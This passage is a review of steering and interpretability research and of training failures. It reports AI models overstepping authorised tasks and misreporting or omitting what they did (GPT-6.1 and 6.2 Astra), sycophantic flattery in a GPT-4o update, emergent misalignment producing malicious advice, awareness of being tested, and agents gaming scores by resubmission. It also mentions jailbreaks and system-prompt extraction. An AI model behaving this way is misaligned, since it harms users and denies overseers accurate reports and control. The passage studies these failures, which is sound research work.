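On several of the site's forums, the features did about as well as fine-tuning did in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their procedure on seven forums and one layer, and it also worked on a layer they had not used for tuning. Prompting scored higher with the new labels too, so simpler topics explain some of the gain. The comparison also favours the features because AxBench tested steering on 500 preset concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches.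 They have shown that some features steer well, but not that an autoencoder will have a good feature for whatever concept a user needs.

Even so, they describe steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model, and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for products. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured that damage by comparing 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 15 measures that include fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to harmful requests. No method that changes activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. One such method, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 on the larger model, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures.

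Stronger steering generally had more side effects. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the replies often still expressed the concept but were less fluent and less relevant. They still see a use for steering, because its strength is adjustable and some methods can express a concept more strongly than a prompt does.

How much steering harms a model's other abilities also depends on what the vector is for. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that pushes only those activations that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. On Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model from Meta, steering towards compassion largely preserved the model's abilities, but steering towards honesty lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 16 points. This was because neutral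 tokens fell on the "dishonest" side of the boundary, so the method changed their activations when no correction was needed.

### Good detectors that steer badly

In AxBench, linear probes and difference-of-means vectors were almost equally good at detecting concepts, but the probes scored less than half as high on steering. With autoencoders, choosing the feature that best detects a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

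*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Language models sometimes invent facts about people or things that don't exist. From the fifth layer onwards, a single direction in the activations separated fake names from real ones perfectly, with a score of 1.000. Pushing the activations along that direction barely changed the model's behaviour, and any effect it had made the inventions worse. A different direction did make the model decline to answer, but it detected fake names only weakly. In four models, the cosine between the two directions was between 0.12 and 0.20, so they were nearly at right angles.

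One explanation is that a probe can use any information that helps it to tell two groups apart. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a direction may predict a concept through variation that merely accompanies it. A small invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose that a layer has two units with activations

h = (s + 5n, n),

where s is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated noise. The direction (1, −5) gives (s + 5n) − 5n = s, so it detects the concept perfectly. But the model represents the concept along (1, 0), and the cosine between the two directions is only 0.196. Someone who steers along the probe mostly changes the second unit, which contains nothing about the concept. The difference of means finds (1, 0), provided the noise has the same average in both groups. This could explain why difference-of-means vectors steered better than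 probes in AxBench, although nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole gap.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* proposes that a mechanism later in the model, which copies the name into the answer, overwhelms the signal that the name is fake. If so, a more accurate detector would not help, because the model already has the information but this part of its output doesn't depend on it. Turning the detector's vector 15 degrees towards the direction that steers the model raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60% on a separate test. If the cosine between the two directions was originally 0.16, this turn raises it to about 0.41, so the new vector contains much more of the steering direction while staying close to the detector.

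Directions that are useful for detecting a concept do often steer it too. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) found this and calls it perhaps its most surprising result, since there is no reason to expect, for instance, that a direction which tells two languages apart would help to translate between them. Jørgensen and Hansen's successful features are similar evidence, because dropping the part of their selection that measured a feature's effect on the output made little difference. ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect and steer fairly well if researchers train it for both.

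Directions can also transfer between models better for detecting a concept than for steering the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that probes kept most of their accuracy when transferred to a model from another family, while difference-of-means vectors lost more of their steering effect in most pairs of models.

A direction can detect a concept well even if the model doesn't use that direction. Successful steering shows that the direction affects the output, but many directions will do that if the push is strong enough. Steering best supports a description of a direction when the description predicted the specific change in output, as with the swap of "Texas" for "California", and an equally strong push in a random direction doesn't produce that change.

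Some methods, including persona vectors, use the same vector v to monitor and steer a model. Subtracting αv from the activation h lowers the reading along v by exactly α when v has length 1, whether or not the model's behaviour changes. Someone who suppresses a trait this way therefore has to check the model's replies.

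## Changing outputs by training, in experiments and released models

A steering vector works only while a program adds it to the activations, whereas the effects of training last and extend to kinds of input that nobody considered. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models after they have learned to predict text. It first fine-tunes them on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training updates the weights to make the higher-rated responses more likely.

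### Two rules that earn the same ratings

Neither step specifies how the model should arrive at a good response. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model has to judge whether a claim is true. Let c be 1 if the evidence supports the claim and −1 if it doesn't, and let u be 1 if the user believes the claim and −1 if not. The model answers "true" when

S = w₁c + w₂u

is positive. In every training conversation the user happens to be right, so c and u are always equal. The weights (2, 0) follow the evidence and the weights (0, 2) follow the user, but they give identical answers and earn identical ratings. They differ only when a user is wrong. With c = 1 and u = −1, the first pair gives S = 2 and the answer "true", while the second gives S = −2 and agrees with the mistaken user.

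In this example, the starting weights determine which rule the model ends up with. Because c equals u in every training case, the gradient is the same for both weights, so each update changes them equally. Training therefore changes the sum w₁ + w₂ but not the difference w₁ − w₂, which determines the answer whenever the user is wrong. If training brings the sum to 2, a model that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5) and gives the answer the evidence supports in those cases, while one that starts at (0, 1) ends at (0.5, 1.5) and gives the user's answer.

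Adding conversations with mistaken users would distinguish these two rules, but a large model could still learn many other rules that agree on every example in the longer list.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and extends it. "Write insecure code" and "act like a malicious character" both fit the training examples, and the new answers looked more like the second rule.

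*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model retrained this way can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse. This differs from the effect of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a model on one of these sets, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the replies, flagging only those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

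| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on wrong advice or insecure code | Broad misalignment |
| Fine-tuning on correct advice or secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers | Broad misalignment in many areas |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

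Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Part of that gap may come from the grading, which classed satirical replies as incoherent instead of misaligned. Misalignment emerged when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but the code data had to be 75% bad. In other experiments that Wang and colleagues cite, models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

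The reinforcement-learning result is the most informative about which rule a model learns. When a model is fine-tuned on wrong answers written by a language model, it could be copying hints of a malicious author in the text. A reward is a single number per response, so it carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

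### A feature for a "toxic persona"

To find out what the training had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then

1. measured each feature's average activation on the 44 questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad data;
2. kept the 1,000 features that had risen most;
3. added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent;
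4. read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play one. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Pushing the original GPT-4o along the toxic-persona direction made it answer like a comically evil character, and pushing the retrained models the other way suppressed their misalignment. The suppression is better evidence, because the researchers had picked the features for their effect on the original model.

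Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. After reinforcement learning on wrong answers, some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in those steps.

The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training error by making bad code or bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. This resembles the invented model that began at (0, 1), where training amplified an existing tendency.

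Two studies from 2026 support the idea that the starting model matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model has been made, and compares its interventions with random directions of the same size. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training predicted how well aligned its answers were afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage. They found no strong example, though such solutions may still exist. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions work that looks for them by penalising departures from the original model's outputs.

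No single feature explains all the bad behaviour. Steering the model along the toxic-persona direction produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. Training on each bad dataset produced a different mixture of bad behaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any one feature.

### Two ways to reverse the effect

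Interpretation helped Wang and colleagues steer a model away from the toxic persona, but they also found a fix that required no interpretation. They took the GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

The two retrained models barely differed on the 44 questions, but the one given health training was more likely to keep writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in another area mainly suppresses the broad misalignment without undoing what the model learned from the original training.

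Interpretation had a clearer advantage in detecting misalignment. When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, the toxic-persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on that test but was more deceptive on others. In the first case, the increased activity doesn't prove that the model had a hidden fault, since the model may only have been closer to developing one.

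Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early warning, much as persona vectors are used for monitoring. Training a model to keep the features' activations low would be riskier, because the optimiser might change the measurement without changing the behaviour, a problem that Olah and colleagues raised in 2018.

They also acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared two models separated by one short round of training. Those conditions seldom hold for released models.

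### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

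The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how reweighting the signals can do this even if no individual score changes.

| Reply | Primary reward | User-feedback reward | Total with 20% feedback | Total with 40% feedback |
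|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With 20% of the weight on feedback, training favours the honest reply. With 40%, it favours the flattering one.

If OpenAI's account is right, this failure differs from the example with c and u, where the ratings couldn't distinguish a good rule from a bad one. Here the bad rule may have received higher ratings. The training would then have worked as designed, but on a reward that didn't match what the company wanted.

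None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch the update measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The trial with those users relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward signal. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

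The weights may not be the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the reversal and found differences that could have produced the flattery. OpenAI's list of fixes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* includes both training techniques and system prompts. Running the new weights with the old prompt, and the old weights with the new one, would show how much each contributed, but OpenAI's account of the failure reports no such comparison.

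### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work.

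The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed to improve on these points. OpenAI called it its most aligned model yet and said it kept more closely to what people intended and authorised. Good behaviour in one version evidently doesn't carry over automatically to the next.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", including its tendency to give up on hard tasks. Training for that improvement may have caused the behaviour. A reward for finishing hard tasks could teach a model to keep trying within the limits or to keep trying by any available means. If most training tasks can be finished within the limits, the two rules earn nearly the same reward. This is a conjecture, and none of these reports describes an experiment that tests it or names a feature inside the model that caused the behaviour.

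OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access limits what a model can do during training, whatever rule it has learned.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. This makes good results harder to interpret, because a model that stays within scope only during tests would score the same as one that always does.

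Only the developer knows what changed in training and what the unpublished tests found, so self-reported cases are often the best evidence that a fault reached users or that somebody caught it. They are weak evidence of how common such faults are, because companies choose which ones to describe and in how much detail. Companies also seldom identify an internal cause. The GPT-4o update, for example, combined several changes, and OpenAI published no comparison of the model's features before and after it, like the one Wang and colleagues made for a single change.

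### Evidence that training usually works

These failures stand out partly because prompts and training steer current models well on most ordinary requests. In AxBench, a plain prompt got the model to express a chosen concept better than any steering vector did. Developers can also use prompts to adjust behaviour related to the Astra problem. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a guide for cases where the model pauses too readily for confirmation. The guide suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and carry on, but to stop before destructive actions or if the scope of the task changes substantially.

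OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of difficult business tasks, such as avoiding the deletion of data. That is a large relative improvement, but the percentage alone doesn't show how often either model failed. Because the test deliberately covers hard cases, it doesn't measure success on everyday tasks.

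Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the broadest experimental evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, mostly in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

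For each of three to five tests per fault, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

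For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test that the agents never saw. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every comparison they reduced the fault in simulated conversations of up to five turns. But when the agents optimised against a single test, the improvement did not generalise. This fits the example with c and u, because more wrong rules can pass a single test than can pass several different ones.

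The agents also beat 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the researchers' ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result.

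Most of the successful methods needed no description of the model's internal parts. About three quarters of all proposals took training data from the target model's own responses. Interpretation helped with jailbreaks, though it wasn't necessary for the other faults. For jailbreaks, the agents combined training with edits to the direction that controls refusal, which earlier researchers had found by studying activations.

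In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 used simple templates and public datasets to assemble about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The agent had optimised against that audit, so the 65% score is less independent than the results on unseen tests.

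The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits this limit. The limit is important because the agents need a test to optimise against, and OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy among its release checks in April 2025. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A correction that works in isolation could weaken when a developer combines it with other changes, as may have happened to the signal that kept GPT-4o from flattering its users.
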